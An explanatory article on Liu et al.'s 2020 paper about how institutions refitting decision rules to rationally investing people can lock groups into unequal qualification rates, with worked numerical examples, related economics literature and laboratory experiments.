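# The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making (Liu et al., 2020)

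## The feedback between a decision rule and the people it judges

When an institution uses a statistical rule to decide whom to admit, hire or lend to, people adjust their behaviour to the rule, and the institution later refits the rule to the people who have adjusted. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu et al., 2020) models this loop mathematically to find when it leads to unequal outcomes between groups. Lydia T. Liu, of the University of California, Berkeley, began the work as an intern at Microsoft Research. She wrote the paper with Ashia Wilson, Adam Tauman Kalai, Christian Borgs and Jennifer Chayes of Microsoft Research and Nika Haghtalab of Cornell University. They presented it in Barcelona in January 2020 at FAT*, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

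In a post for Microsoft Research, Liu illustrates the feedback loop with a university that admits students by their score on the SAT, an American college-entrance test. In one group the qualified students score above 1200, and in the other they score above 1500. The university starts with a cutoff of 1400, so it turns away qualified students from the first group who score between 1200 and 1400. Studying hard is then less likely to get members of that group admitted, and fewer of them do it. The next year the university finds fewer qualified applicants between 1200 and 1500 and raises the cutoff to 1500, which reduces the incentive to study even further.

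The university wants qualified students and applies one cutoff to everyone, with no ill will toward the 1200 group. If unqualified students always score below their own group's mark, the score perfectly separates qualified from unqualified students within each group. The setting is then *group-realizable*, meaning that each group has its own errorless rule. A setting is *realizable* when some available rule classifies everyone correctly. The problem arises because the university uses a *joint rule*, one decision rule for all groups, when the groups need different ones.

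### Beliefs that confirm themselves

The model builds on one from labour economics. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) imagined employers who assign workers to a better or a worse job. The workers belong to two initially identical groups, in which skill is equally hard to acquire and skilled workers do equally well on tests. An employer sees a worker's group and a single noisy measure of skill, such as a test score, but can't see whether the worker is skilled, so the employer also relies on a belief about what share of the group is skilled.

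An employer who thinks few members of a group are skilled requires a higher signal from them before assigning them to the good job. Workers facing that standard gain less from acquiring the skill, so fewer acquire it, and the employer's low opinion becomes correct. A higher opinion of the same group could also have become correct in this way. The employers' beliefs match their experience, and they are mistaken only if they attribute the difference in skill to something inherent in the group. One employer with a higher opinion of the group can't fix the problem alone, because workers decide whether to acquire the skill before they know which employer they will meet.

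Coate and Loury examined whether affirmative action would eliminate the stereotype, modelling it as a requirement that employers give the good job to both groups at the same rate. They found that it must do so under some conditions, but that under others, which they considered equally plausible, the gap survives in what they called a patronizing equilibrium. In this equilibrium, employers who still think badly of a group meet the quota by lowering the standard for that group, whose members can then get the good job without the skill.

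The paper's example has a test with three results (pass, unclear, fail). We can use illustrative numbers to see how bad the outcome can be. Suppose skilled workers have a 30% chance of passing and unskilled workers have an 80% chance of failing, and everyone else gets an unclear result. The good job is worth 1 to a worker, and the cost of acquiring the skill is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across workers. An employer gains 1 by giving the job to a skilled worker and loses 2 by giving it to an unskilled one.

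Employers give majority workers the good job even when their test results are unclear, but they require minority workers to pass. Skill therefore raises a majority worker's chance of the good job from 20% to 100%, and 80% of the majority become skilled. It raises a minority worker's chance from zero to 30%, so 30% of the minority become skilled. Both policies make business sense given the share of skilled workers in each group.

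Under the quota, if the minority makes up less than about 28% of workers, employers lose less by promoting minority workers who failed the test than by holding back majority workers with unclear results. The process settles with employers promoting every skilled minority worker and 80% of the unskilled ones. Skill then adds only 20 percentage points to a minority worker's chance of promotion, and the share who acquire it drops from 30% to 20%. The share of the minority holding the good job rises from 9% to 84%.

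### What Liu and colleagues changed

Liu and colleagues keep the worker's calculation but change what the institution sees. A person's features can have any number of dimensions, so the institution can consider a CV, a recommendation letter and a test score together, and its rule can be any classifier instead of a cutoff on one score. This brings the model closer to how employers and colleges use machine learning. The model also allows equally qualified people from different groups to have different features. Liu and colleagues point out that letter writers describe competent men and women differently, and that affluent students can afford different extracurricular activities.

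The conclusions change when groups differ in their features (in the admissions example, a single score). Suppose two groups had the same features at each level of qualification and the same costs. Any joint rule would then accept qualified people at the same rate in both groups, and likewise unqualified people. Members of both groups would face the same incentive, so the groups would end up with equal shares of qualified people. Coate and Loury also remark that forcing employers to treat equal test scores equally would equalise investment, but they set the idea aside because a regulator can't observe everything an employer relies on.

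Inequality in the 1993 model requires employers to hold the two groups to different standards, but in the 2020 model it can arise even when the institution applies the same rule to everyone. This makes the 2020 result more troubling for anyone who regards identical treatment as a safeguard.

A joint rule also links the groups' interests. Fang and Moro (2010) observe in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* that, without a quota, Coate and Loury's two groups don't affect each other, so the better-off group loses nothing if the other escapes its bad equilibrium. Under a joint rule, however, raising the university's cutoff from 1400 to 1500 makes the rule worse for one group and better for the other.

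### One round of the loop

The *qualification rate*, π, is the share of a group that has become qualified. The *decision rule* (Liu and colleagues say "assessment rule") accepts or rejects people based on their observable features. Its *true positive rate*, TPR, is the share of a group's qualified people whom it accepts, and its *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of the group's unqualified people whom it accepts. An accepted person gains a *reward* w, whether or not they are qualified. The *cost distribution* G gives the share of people, G(c), whose cost of becoming qualified is less than c.

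In each round a new batch of people decide whether to invest. They know the current rule but don't yet know what their own features will be, so they go by how the rule treats their group. Someone with cost C who invests can expect w × TPR − C. Someone who doesn't invest can expect w × FPR, since the rule lets some unqualified people through. A person therefore invests when

w(TPR − FPR) > C,

and the group's qualification rate becomes

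π = G(w(TPR − FPR)).

Then the institution moves. It gains an amount p from each qualified person it accepts and loses an amount c from each unqualified person it accepts, while rejections bring neither gain nor loss. If n is a group's share of the population, the institution picks the rule that maximises the sum, over all groups, of

p × TPR × π × n − c × FPR × (1 − π) × n.

It fits this rule to the current qualification rates and doesn't try to foresee how the next batch of people will react.

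We can work through one round of Liu et al.'s university example with invented numbers. Each group has 1,000 members. Costs are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, so G(c) = c, and the reward is 0.8. In the 1200 group, qualified members' scores are spread evenly between 1200 and 1600, and unqualified members score below 1200. In the 1500 group, qualified members score above 1500, and unqualified members' scores are spread evenly between 1000 and 1500. The university gains 1 for each qualified student it admits and loses 2 for each unqualified one.

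| | Cutoff at 1400 | Cutoff at 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1200 group: TPR − FPR | 0.50 − 0 | 0.25 − 0 |
| 1200 group: qualification rate | 40% | 20% |
| 1500 group: TPR − FPR | 1 − 0.20 | 1 − 0 |
| 1500 group: qualification rate | 64% | 80% |

At the starting cutoff of 1400, 400 members of the 1200 group and 640 members of the 1500 group become qualified. Between 1400 and 1500, the university then gains 100 by admitting 100 qualified students from the 1200 group but loses 144 by admitting 72 unqualified students from the 1500 group, so it raises the cutoff to 1500. Raising it further would only exclude qualified students.

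In the next round, the 1200 group's rate halves to 20% and the other group's rises to 80%. Lowering the cutoff to 1400 would admit 50 qualified students and 40 unqualified ones, a gain of 50 against a loss of 80, so the university keeps its current cutoff. The rates then stay at 20% and 80%. This is an *equilibrium*, a set of qualification rates that does not change after the institution and the individuals have each responded to the other.

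At a cutoff of 1400, the university accepts every qualified member of the 1500 group, yet the table shows that only 64% of the group invest, fewer than at a cutoff of 1500. Fewer invest because a fifth of the unqualified members also get in, which makes staying unqualified more attractive. A rule that rejected a fifth of the qualified members and accepted no unqualified ones would produce the same 64%, because the formula uses only the difference between the acceptance rates of qualified and unqualified members.

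A rule that accepts everyone gives people as little reason to invest as a rule that rejects everyone, a point Fang and Moro also make about Coate and Loury's model. The patronizing equilibrium destroys the incentive in the same way, because employers there accept unskilled minority workers as well as all the skilled ones.

### Investment and gaming

All of this assumes that people respond to a rule by actually becoming qualified. In Liu and colleagues' model, investing changes a person's qualification, which then changes their features. For example, a student who takes advanced courses in high school learns the material and looks different on paper as a result.

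Other researchers study people who change their features without changing their qualifications. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) give the example of an SAT preparation course that teaches test-taking tricks, which raises a student's score without making the student readier for college. Candidates in their model can raise their features, but their original features determine whether they are qualified. Raising features by a given amount is at least as hard for one group as for the other. The institution publishes a single rule, knowing that candidates will game it. Because it can't correct for both groups' gaming at once, it accepts some unqualified members of the group that can game the rule more easily and rejects some qualified members of the other.

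Paying for a poor student's test preparation subsidises gaming, and Hu and colleagues find cases in which such a subsidy leaves both groups worse off. Liu and colleagues instead consider subsidies for investment, such as paying the student's tuition at a good high school.

In practice, people's responses can mix gaming with real improvement. Hu and colleagues concede that preparation courses also teach some of the content that the SAT covers. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) let people choose between gaming and improvement, assuming that improvement is harder and tends to raise the score further. They find that a firm that anticipates these choices sets stricter cutoffs, which steers unqualified people towards improvement. A firm that fails to anticipate them and imposes a fairness constraint can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive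 to improve, which is close to what Coate and Loury found for quotas three decades earlier. Liu and colleagues leave out gaming, so their results fit best where the features are hard to change without real learning.

### Four ways to compare equilibria

The feedback loop may have several equilibria, and some can be much more desirable than others. Liu and colleagues compare them on four measures and use the same measures to judge two remedies: *decoupling*, which fits a separate rule to each group, and a *subsidy*, which lowers the cost of becoming qualified.

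- **Stability.** An equilibrium is stable if the process returns to it after a small disturbance, such as a measurement error. The university's cutoff of 1500 passes: a slight change in the rates would still leave 1500 as its best choice. Some processes never settle, and the rates keep moving through the same values in a *limit cycle*.
- **Each group's qualification rate.** The ceiling is G(w), the rate that a group reaches when the rule judges it without error. In the worked example the ceiling is 80%. The 1500 group attains it and the 1200 group gets a quarter of the way.
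- **Balance.** This is the largest gap in qualification rates between any two groups, here 60 percentage points. An equilibrium with no gap is fully balanced.
- **The institution's utility.** At a cutoff of 1500 the university admits 850 qualified students and no unqualified ones, for a total of 850.

These measures can conflict. A cutoff of about 1333 would bring both of the university's groups to a rate of 53%, and slightly more students would be qualified overall. But the university's utility would fall to about 578, and it could immediately increase that utility by raising the cutoff again, so the balanced outcome would not last.

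## When a single group can get stuck at a low qualification rate

In the university example, the 1200 group ended at a quarter of its ceiling because the university judged it by a cutoff that suited the other group. A group can also get stuck at a low qualification rate when the institution sets a rule for that group alone. Whether this can happen depends mainly on how well the institution can tell qualified people from unqualified ones.

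### When the institution makes few errors or none

Suppose some available rule makes no errors. As long as the group contains both qualified and unqualified people, the institution can't do better than this rule, because it accepts exactly the people the institution gains from accepting. The group then reaches its ceiling, G(w), in one round from any such starting point, whether 5% or 60% of its members are qualified. Liu and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.1 that this ceiling is the only equilibrium other than zero. The result also holds for several groups if a single rule makes no errors for any of them.

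A qualification rate of zero can remain an equilibrium because an institution gains nothing by accepting people from a group with no qualified members. Rejecting everyone is then as good as using the errorless rule, and nobody invests in becoming qualified if everyone is rejected.

Theorem 3.2 covers rules that are almost errorless. It concerns one group and an institution that gains as much from accepting a qualified person as it loses from accepting an unqualified one. Suppose some rule rejects at most a share ε of the qualified people and accepts at most a share ε of the unqualified. Suppose also that the group's starting rate lies between s and 1 − s, where s is a margin that excludes extreme starting points. If G doesn't rise too steeply and the ceiling lies far enough inside the same range, the group ends with a qualification rate of at least

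G(w(1 − ε/s)).

With uniform costs, a reward of 0.8, ε = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the qualification rate ends at 72% or more, where the maximum possible is 80%.

The bound divides ε by s because errors that are rare in the whole group can still affect a large share of its qualified members when few people are qualified. The institution's best rule misjudges at most a share ε of the whole group, since otherwise the almost errorless rule would do better. But all of these errors may fall on the qualified. If 10% of the group is qualified, misjudging 1% of the group can mean rejecting a tenth of its qualified members, which lowers TPR − FPR to 0.9. If only 0.5% of the group is qualified, which is below the margin, a rule with 1% errors may accept about twice as many unqualified people as qualified ones. The institution may then prefer to reject everyone, in which case the group's qualification rate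 falls to zero.

### When errors are unavoidable

If no rule is nearly error-free, the institution's best rule depends on how many people are currently qualified. This can trap a group, as an example with invented numbers, based on Coate and Loury's pass/unclear/fail test, shows. Half of the qualified people pass and half get an unclear result. Of the unqualified, 30% get an unclear result and the rest fail. The institution gains 1 from each qualified person it accepts and loses 1 from each unqualified one, and the reward for being accepted is 1.

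The institution accepts everyone who passes and rejects everyone who fails. Accepting people with unclear results benefits the institution only if 0.5π > 0.3(1 − π), that is, if the qualification rate π is above 37.5%. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if it accepts them and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 if it rejects them.

Suppose 30% of people have costs below 0.5 and 60% have costs below 0.7. A group that starts with 50% qualified gets the lenient rule, so 60% of the next batch invest and the institution keeps the lenient rule. A group that starts with 35% qualified gets the strict rule, so 30% invest and the institution keeps the strict rule. The two groups are otherwise identical, yet one ends up with twice the qualification rate of the other because it started 15 percentage points higher.

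The trap depends on costs as well as errors. Here 30% of people have costs between 0.5 and 0.7, and whether they invest depends on the rule. If costs were uniform between 0 and 1, half of the group would invest even under the strict rule. The qualification rate would then rise above 37.5%, so the institution would relax its rule and the group would settle at 70%, whatever its starting rate.

Proposition 5.1 gives a general condition for multiple equilibria. Let β(π) be TPR − FPR under the institution's best rule when the qualification rate is π. When almost nobody is qualified, the institution rejects everyone, and when everybody is qualified, it accepts everyone. Both policies make β zero, so nobody invests. Suppose that at some rate x in between, the institution's best rule would lead more than a fraction x of people to invest. Then, as π goes from 0 to 1, the fraction who invest, G(wβ(π)),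 starts out below π, rises above it and ends up below it again. It must equal π at least twice, and each of these points is an equilibrium.

The proof requires that β and G be continuous and that no observable feature guarantee that a person is qualified. The three-result test violates both requirements, because β jumps from 0.5 to 0.7 at a qualification rate of 37.5% and only qualified people pass. The test therefore illustrates the mechanism, but the proposition doesn't cover it. The group also can't get stuck at a rate of zero in this example, because the institution always accepts people who pass.

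Coate and Loury proved a version of this result for a single test score, and Liu and colleagues extend it to any set of features. An institution therefore can't avoid the problem by collecting more information about applicants unless that information also makes errors rare. Liu and colleagues add that, for any differentiable β and any number of stable equilibria, some cost distribution produces that many.

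Their condition for stability appears to contain a slip, however. The paper calls an equilibrium locally stable whenever G′(wβ) < |β′| and derives this from the chain rule. But by the chain rule, the slope of G(wβ(π)) is w·G′(wβ)·β′, and a small disturbance dies out when the size of this slope is below 1:

w·G′(wβ)·|β′| < 1.

With uniform costs and a reward of 1, the paper's inequality requires |β′| > 1, while the corrected one requires |β′| < 1. The slip doesn't affect the proof that several equilibria exist.

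### Institutions that anticipate the response

The low equilibrium in the test example is also bad for the institution. For every 1,000 people, it earns 600 − 120 = 480 at the high equilibrium and only 150 at the low one. It stays at the low one because it takes the 30% rate as given and doesn't consider how people would respond to a different rule. At that rate, accepting unclear results would add 150 qualified people and 210 unqualified ones, reducing its earnings from 150 to 90. But if it announced the lenient rule anyway, 60% of the next batch would invest and it would earn 480.

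Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, compare reactive and anticipating employers in Coate and Loury's model. They prove that, under conditions on wages and the test, an anticipating employer ends up with a more skilled workforce than a reactive employer has at any equilibrium. In their extreme case, where an employer loses nothing by hiring an unskilled worker, a reactive employer hires everyone, so nobody acquires the skill. An anticipating employer does better by keeping a standard.

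Anticipation can also narrow the gap between groups. Suppose that gains and losses are equal and that TPR − FPR exceeds 1 − ε at some cutoff. If wages are high enough, the gap in skill is less than ε under an anticipating employer, while a large gap may persist under a reactive one. This wage condition is strict because every worker must find the skill worth acquiring under that cutoff. Somerstep and colleagues also prove that the gap closes completely when wages are low, under further assumptions about the employer's utility and the distribution of costs.

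Anticipating employers may make workers worse off. In simulations where skill varies continuously, Somerstep and colleagues find that these employers generally get more qualified workers but lower the workers' total welfare. The extreme case suggests that this happens because workers who would have been hired without the skill now have to bear the cost of acquiring it. When Somerstep and colleagues then let employers compete over wages and let the cost of skill differ between groups, anticipating employers discriminated about as much as reactive ones, and in one set of simulations they did not increase skill either.

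The institution's objective also matters. In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty (2025) study a designer who commits to a rule knowing how people will respond. They prove that when higher scores are better evidence of compliance (their term for becoming qualified), the best rule is always a single threshold, though it may be reversed so that it rewards people with low scores. In one of their examples, 16% of people would comply without any reward, and the designer wants to maximise accuracy. The best ordinary threshold is 85% accurate and leads 91% of people to comply, while a reversed threshold is 87% accurate and leads only 7% to comply. The designer prefers the reversed threshold because people are easy to classify when almost nobody complies.

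The institution in Liu et al. would not do this, because it maximises profit and its payoffs satisfy the conditions under which Penn and Patty rule out reversed thresholds that discourage compliance. When gains and losses are equal, profit and accuracy differ only by 1 − π, the share of people who are unqualified, because accuracy also counts correct rejections. Maximising either one leads to the same rule if the qualification rate π is fixed. But if the institution can influence π, maximising accuracy gives it a reason to keep people unqualified. Whether foresight helps a trapped group therefore depends on what the institution maximises.

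### Outcomes the institution never sees

Liu and colleagues assume that the institution knows its true and false positive rates exactly, for the whole population. In practice, an employer learns whether people are qualified only after hiring them, and never learns this about the people it rejects. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this selective labels problem could bias the institution's estimates.

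In the test example, the problem could make the low equilibrium harder to leave. Out of 1,000 people, the institution accepts the 150 who pass, and all of them turn out to be qualified. Another 360 people get unclear results, and the institution never observes that 150 of them are also qualified. If the share of qualified people in this group rose enough to make accepting them worthwhile, the institution would have no direct evidence of the change.

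Liu and colleagues note that an institution can, in theory, correct the bias by accepting a few people at random and reweighting the results. For instance, it could accept one in twenty of the people with unclear results, 18 in all, and count each outcome twenty times. The institution would lose about 3 per round on average, but an estimate based on 18 people is very rough. Liu and colleagues say the problem remains large in practice and needs solutions specific to each field.

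The problem also weakens an advantage that Liu et al. claim for their results on errorless and almost errorless rules. They say a decision maker can check from data whether such a rule exists and, if it does, be confident that the group is heading for a nearly optimal qualification rate. But the check requires the false negative rate, which an institution can't compute from the people it accepted.

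### Whether people respond as the model assumes

Laboratory experiments have tested the model's assumption that people know their group's prospects and act on them. In *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013) had 90 students in Melbourne play workers from a disadvantaged group, with computers playing the employers. They used Coate and Loury's test, which has three possible results. The good job paid 100 points more than the other, and in each round every student drew a new cost of investing between 0 and 100 points. The students played first without a quota, then with one, and then without it again.

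Feltovich and colleagues ran three versions of the game. The model predicts that the quota will close the gap in the "benign" version, raise investment only part of the way in the "patronizing" version and reduce investment in the "worsening" version. The table shows how often the students invested, with the model's predictions in brackets.

| Version | Before the quota | During the quota | After the quota |
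|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 45% (10%) | 51% (40%) | 48% (40%) |
| Patronizing | 41% (10%) | 36% (20%) | 31% (10%) |
| Worsening | 59% (40%) | 46% (20%) | 48% (40%) |

The students invested more than the model predicts in every case. They responded to incentives, investing less often when their cost was higher and, before the quota, investing most in the version where investing paid best. But the difference between that version and the others was only 14 to 18 percentage points, compared with the predicted 30. Feltovich and colleagues describe the support for the theory as mixed.

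Over-investment on this scale could keep a group from being stuck at a low qualification rate. In the benign version, the model's employers apply a lenient standard to a group in which 40% are qualified. The students invested 45% of the time under the strict standard, so an employer that refitted its rule to them would have switched to the lenient one. The strict standard stayed in place only because the experimenters fixed it during the first stage.

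*Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) had similarly found that subjects easily reproduced most features of the benign equilibrium but diverged from the patronizing one. An earlier version of the study, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007), attributes the over-investment to a certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure outcome. This makes sense for the patronizing equilibrium, where every skilled worker gets the good job. But it can't be the full explanation, because students in Feltovich and colleagues' benign version invested almost half the time before the quota, when investing raised their chance of the good job by only 10 percentage points.

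Other evidence suggests that a bad start can have lasting effects. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2021), 268 participants played the firms and the workers, who were either "green" or "purple". For the first ten rounds, investing cost purple workers 600 tokens and green workers 200. The experimenters then lowered the purple workers' cost to 200. Everyone could see how often workers of each colour had invested and been hired.

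Over the next ten rounds, across three sets of sessions, green workers invested 83–89% of the time and purple workers 50–75%. Firms hired green workers 83–90% of the time and purple workers 52–63%. The hiring gap was statistically significant in all three sets, and the investment gap was significant in two. When the experimenters paid firms extra for hiring purple workers, the disadvantage largely disappeared, but much of it came back once the payments stopped. It came back least when the payments had lasted twenty rounds instead of ten.

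The experiment is good evidence that history can keep identical groups unequal, but it doesn't directly test Liu and colleagues' formula. Firms in the experiment saw no test result, and a worker who was certain to be hired had the strongest reason to invest, whereas in Liu and colleagues' model such a worker has no reason to invest.

The purple workers also over-invested. Investing was worthwhile only if the chance of being hired was at least two-thirds, and firms hired them less often than that. Dianat and colleagues asked participants what they expected the other side to do. Of all choices, 85% were the best response to the participant's stated beliefs, but only 73% were the best response to the public record. People mostly acted sensibly on their beliefs, but those beliefs differed from their group's actual record, and the model does not allow for such a difference. The purple workers'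 beliefs were more optimistic than their record.

Competition between applicants can also change the incentive to invest. In *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*, Cotton, Hickman and Price (2014) argue that research on college admissions tends to neglect how admission policies affect students' investment before college, and they ran a randomised field experiment to study this effect. In a related paper, Cotton and co-authors find that the incentive to invest depends substantially on how strong a person's competitors are, and that preferential treatment can promote investment overall. In Liu and colleagues' model, the institution has no limit on places, so applicants don't directly compete for them.

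People may also value acceptance differently. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang et al., 2025) models two groups that compete under identical rules, where one group expects less from being selected, for instance because its members earn lower wages afterwards. That group rationally puts in less effort. It would also do so in Liu and colleagues' model, even if the decision rule made no errors. With uniformly distributed costs, groups that expect rewards of 0.8 and 0.64 would reach qualification rates of 80% and 64%, respectively.

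Finally, some people can't fully control whether they become qualified. Liu and colleagues give the example of a good business operator who defaults on a loan because of an economic shock. Suppose that investing makes a person qualified only three times out of four. Under an errorless rule with a reward of 0.8, the expected gain from investing falls to 0.6. If investment costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, 60% of people invest and only 45% of the group becomes qualified, even though the institution judges everyone correctly.

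## How one rule for two different groups produces unequal outcomes

The university in the SAT example could settle only at a cutoff of 1500. A cutoff of 1200 would classify the 1200 group without error and lead 80% of its members to become qualified, but it would also admit 408 unqualified students from the 1500 group. By raising the cutoff to 1500, the university would avoid a loss of 816 and give up only 600 qualified students.

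With other scores and payoffs, an institution can settle at either group's cutoff, depending on the starting rates. Liu and colleagues study this in two models that are group-realizable, meaning that each group has a rule that classifies it without error, but in neither model does a single rule do so for both groups.

### Two groups and one score

The score model gives everyone a score between 0 and 1. Qualified members score above 0.4 in one group and above 0.8 in the other, and unqualified members score below their group's dividing line. Scores are uniform within each of these ranges. The cost of becoming qualified is uniform from 0 to 1 and the reward is 0.6, so at most 60% of each group can become qualified. The model also assumes that one group's size times the institution's gain equals the other group's size times the institution's loss, which holds when the groups are the same size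 and the gain equals the loss.

The institution has no reason to pick a cutoff below 0.4 or above 0.8. At a cutoff h between these values, it rejects some qualified members of the 0.4 group but accepts none of the unqualified, so TPR − FPR is (1 − h)/0.6. It accepts all qualified members of the 0.8 group along with some unqualified ones, so TPR − FPR is h/0.8. Raising the cutoff therefore weakens the 0.4 group's incentive to invest and strengthens the 0.8 group's.

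People invest at three equilibria. Liu and colleagues give the qualification rates at cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.8. The other figures are calculated from their formulas, assuming equal groups and an institution that gains or loses 1 for each person it accepts.

| | Cutoff 0.4 | Cutoff 0.571 | Cutoff 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 group's qualification rate | 60% | 42.9% | 20% |
| 0.8 group's qualification rate | 30% | 42.9% | 60% |
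| Average rate | 45% | 42.9% | 40% |
| Institution's utility per person | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.333 |
| Stable? | Yes | No | Yes |

The institution goes to one extreme or the other because the scores are uniform. Each increase of 0.01 in the cutoff excludes the same number of qualified people from the 0.4 group and the same number of unqualified people from the 0.8 group. If the first increase pays, so does every later one up to 0.8. Writing π₁ for the 0.4 group's rate and π₂ for the 0.8 group's, the institution prefers the low cutoff when π₁/0.6 > (1 − π₂)/0.8, or

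4π₁ + 3π₂ > 3.

If both groups start at 40%, the sum on the left side is 2.8. The institution chooses a cutoff of 0.8, the rates move to 20% and 60%, and the sum falls to 2.6, so the cutoff stays there. If both groups start at 45%, the sum is 3.15. The institution chooses a cutoff of 0.4, the rates move to 60% and 30%, and the sum rises to 3.3. Raising both groups' starting rate by five percentage points therefore changes which group ends up behind.

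A group that starts ahead can also end up behind. Suppose the 0.4 group starts at 50% and the 0.8 group at 20%. The sum is 2.6, so the institution picks the high cutoff and the 0.4 group ends 40 points behind. If the 0.4 group instead starts at 35% and the 0.8 group at 60%, the sum is 3.2, so the institution picks the low cutoff and the 0.8 group ends 30 points behind. The high cutoff suits the 0.8 group, but a high rate in that group leaves few unqualified members to screen out, which makes the low cutoff more attractive to the institution.

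At the middle equilibrium, the sum is exactly 3 and the institution is indifferent between all cutoffs from 0.4 to 0.8. The equilibrium exists only if the institution happens to choose 0.571. If both rates rise by one point, the institution moves to 0.4, and if both fall by one point, it moves to 0.8.

In this example, the institution earns most where average qualification is lowest. At a cutoff of 0.8 it accepts no unqualified people, while at 0.4 it accepts half of the 0.8 group's unqualified members. Liu and colleagues suggest that the low cutoff might be more desirable because more people are qualified overall. They also note that the institution doesn't always earn more at the high cutoff. With dividing lines of 0.9 and 0.95 and a reward of 0.15, for instance, it earns about 0.123 at the low cutoff and 0.094 at the high one.

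### Which rewards allow two stable outcomes

Under Proposition 4.1, both extreme cutoffs are stable if the reward lies within a certain range. In the main text, Liu and colleagues print the bounds of this range in the wrong order. For dividing lines of 0.4 and 0.8, the printed lower bound is 0.692 and the printed upper bound is 0.545, so no reward qualifies, including the 0.6 in their own example. The error carries over to Proposition 4.2, which covers rewards outside the range. As printed, Proposition 4.2 implies both that only the high cutoff is stable at a reward of 0.6 and that only the low one is.

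The proof in the appendix has the correct order. With h₁ and h₂ for the lower and higher dividing lines, both cutoffs are stable when

h₂(1 − h₁)/(h₂² + h₁(1 − h₁)) < w < (1 − h₁)²/((1 − h₂)h₂ + (1 − h₁)²).

In the example, this means rewards between about 0.545 and 0.692. Below this range, too few people invest to make the low cutoff worthwhile, so only the high cutoff is stable. Above it, so many people invest that the institution always returns to the low cutoff.

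A larger reward can therefore reduce a group's qualification rate. At a reward of 0.5, the institution settles at the high cutoff, and 17% of the 0.4 group and 50% of the 0.8 group are qualified. At a reward of 0.7, it settles at the low cutoff, and the rates are 70% and 35%. Everyone gains more from being accepted, but the 0.8 group invests less because the low cutoff accepts half of its unqualified members.

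The corrected range contains any rewards only if h₁ + h₂ is above 1. The appendix uses this condition, but the main text omits it. When the sum is below 1, at some rewards neither extreme cutoff lasts. For example, with dividing lines of 0.2 and 0.6 and a reward of 0.8, a cutoff of 0.2 produces rates of 80% and 27%, so the institution prefers a cutoff of 0.6. That cutoff produces rates of 40% and 80%, so the institution prefers 0.2 again.

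In a smaller error, the main text gives both groups the same true positive and false positive rates at the middle cutoff. At that cutoff, 0.571, the institution accepts 71% of the qualified and none of the unqualified in the 0.4 group, but all of the qualified and 29% of the unqualified in the 0.8 group. Only the difference between the true positive and false positive rates is the same for both groups, and that depends on the reward being equal to 1 − h₁, as it is in the example. At a reward of 0.65, the middle equilibrium has a cutoff of about 0.703 and qualification rates of 32% and 57%.

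### Groups that are mirror images

The Gaussian model removes an asymmetry in the score model, where one group's qualified members score higher than the other's and the inequality could be blamed on the test. In the Gaussian model, an institution sees two results for each person, say from a written test and an interview, which together give a point on a plane. Each group's points form a round, bell-shaped cloud, and a straight line through the centre perfectly separates qualified members from unqualified ones. The groups have the same size and costs, and differ only in the direction of their lines.

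The institution must use a single line through the centre for everyone. Suppose the groups' lines are 45 degrees apart and the institution uses group 1's line. Group 2's qualified members occupy 180 degrees of the plane, and 45 of these now fall on the wrong side. The institution therefore rejects a quarter of group 2's qualified members and, by symmetry, accepts a quarter of its unqualified ones. TPR − FPR is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In general, if the angle between the institution's line and a group's own line is a fraction a of 180 degrees, then

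TPR − FPR = 1 − 2a.

If the costs of becoming qualified are uniformly distributed and the reward is 0.8, using group 1's decision boundary leads 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 to become qualified. Using group 2's boundary reverses these rates. A boundary halfway between the two misclassifies an eighth of each group, and 60% of each group becomes qualified.

When an institution gains more from accepting a qualified person than it loses from accepting an unqualified one, both unequal outcomes are stable and the balanced one is unstable (Proposition 4.3).

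For example, an institution might use group 1's line when each group has 1,000 members. It gains 2 for each qualified person it accepts and loses 1 for each unqualified one. If it turned the line slightly towards group 2's, it might misjudge 1% more of group 1 and 1% less of group 2. In group 1, where 80% are qualified, it would reject 8 more qualified people and accept 2 more unqualified ones, losing 18. In group 2, where 40% are qualified, it would accept 4 more qualified people and 6 fewer unqualified ones, gaining 14. It would lose 4 overall, so it leaves the line where it is.

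Rejecting a qualified person is worse for the institution than accepting an unqualified one, so errors do it the most harm in the group with more qualified people. It therefore fits its rule to that group, whose members then have a stronger incentive to invest. If 51% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 are qualified at the start, the rates are 80% and 40% one round later. The group that starts ahead always stays ahead in this model, unlike in the score model.

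The balanced outcome and both unequal outcomes each leave 1,200 of the 2,000 people qualified, but the institution earns 2,000 at the balanced outcome and 2,050 at either unequal one. Liu and colleagues conclude that the institution has no incentive to keep the rates balanced. That conclusion depends on the cost distribution. If 40% of people have costs below 0.4, 75% below 0.6 and 80% below 0.8, the unequal outcomes stay the same, but at the balanced one 75% of each group is qualified and the institution earns about 2,560. The institution would still abandon this better outcome after a small disturbance, because it doesn't anticipate how people will respond.

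*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) describes a related instability in group sizes. In its model, groups grow or shrink according to how accurately a classifier judges them. If the institution keeps retraining the classifier, equilibria where several groups survive can exist, but the process is unlikely to reach them.

### Why the rates can cycle

The Gaussian model has no stable equilibrium if the institution loses more from accepting an unqualified person than it gains from accepting a qualified one. If the payoffs in the example are reversed, the institution gains 1 from each qualified person it accepts and loses 2 from each unqualified one. Misjudging another 1% of a group then reduces its payoff by 8 + 4 = 12 if 80% of the group is qualified, and by 4 + 12 = 16 if 40% is. The institution therefore fits its rule to the less qualified group.

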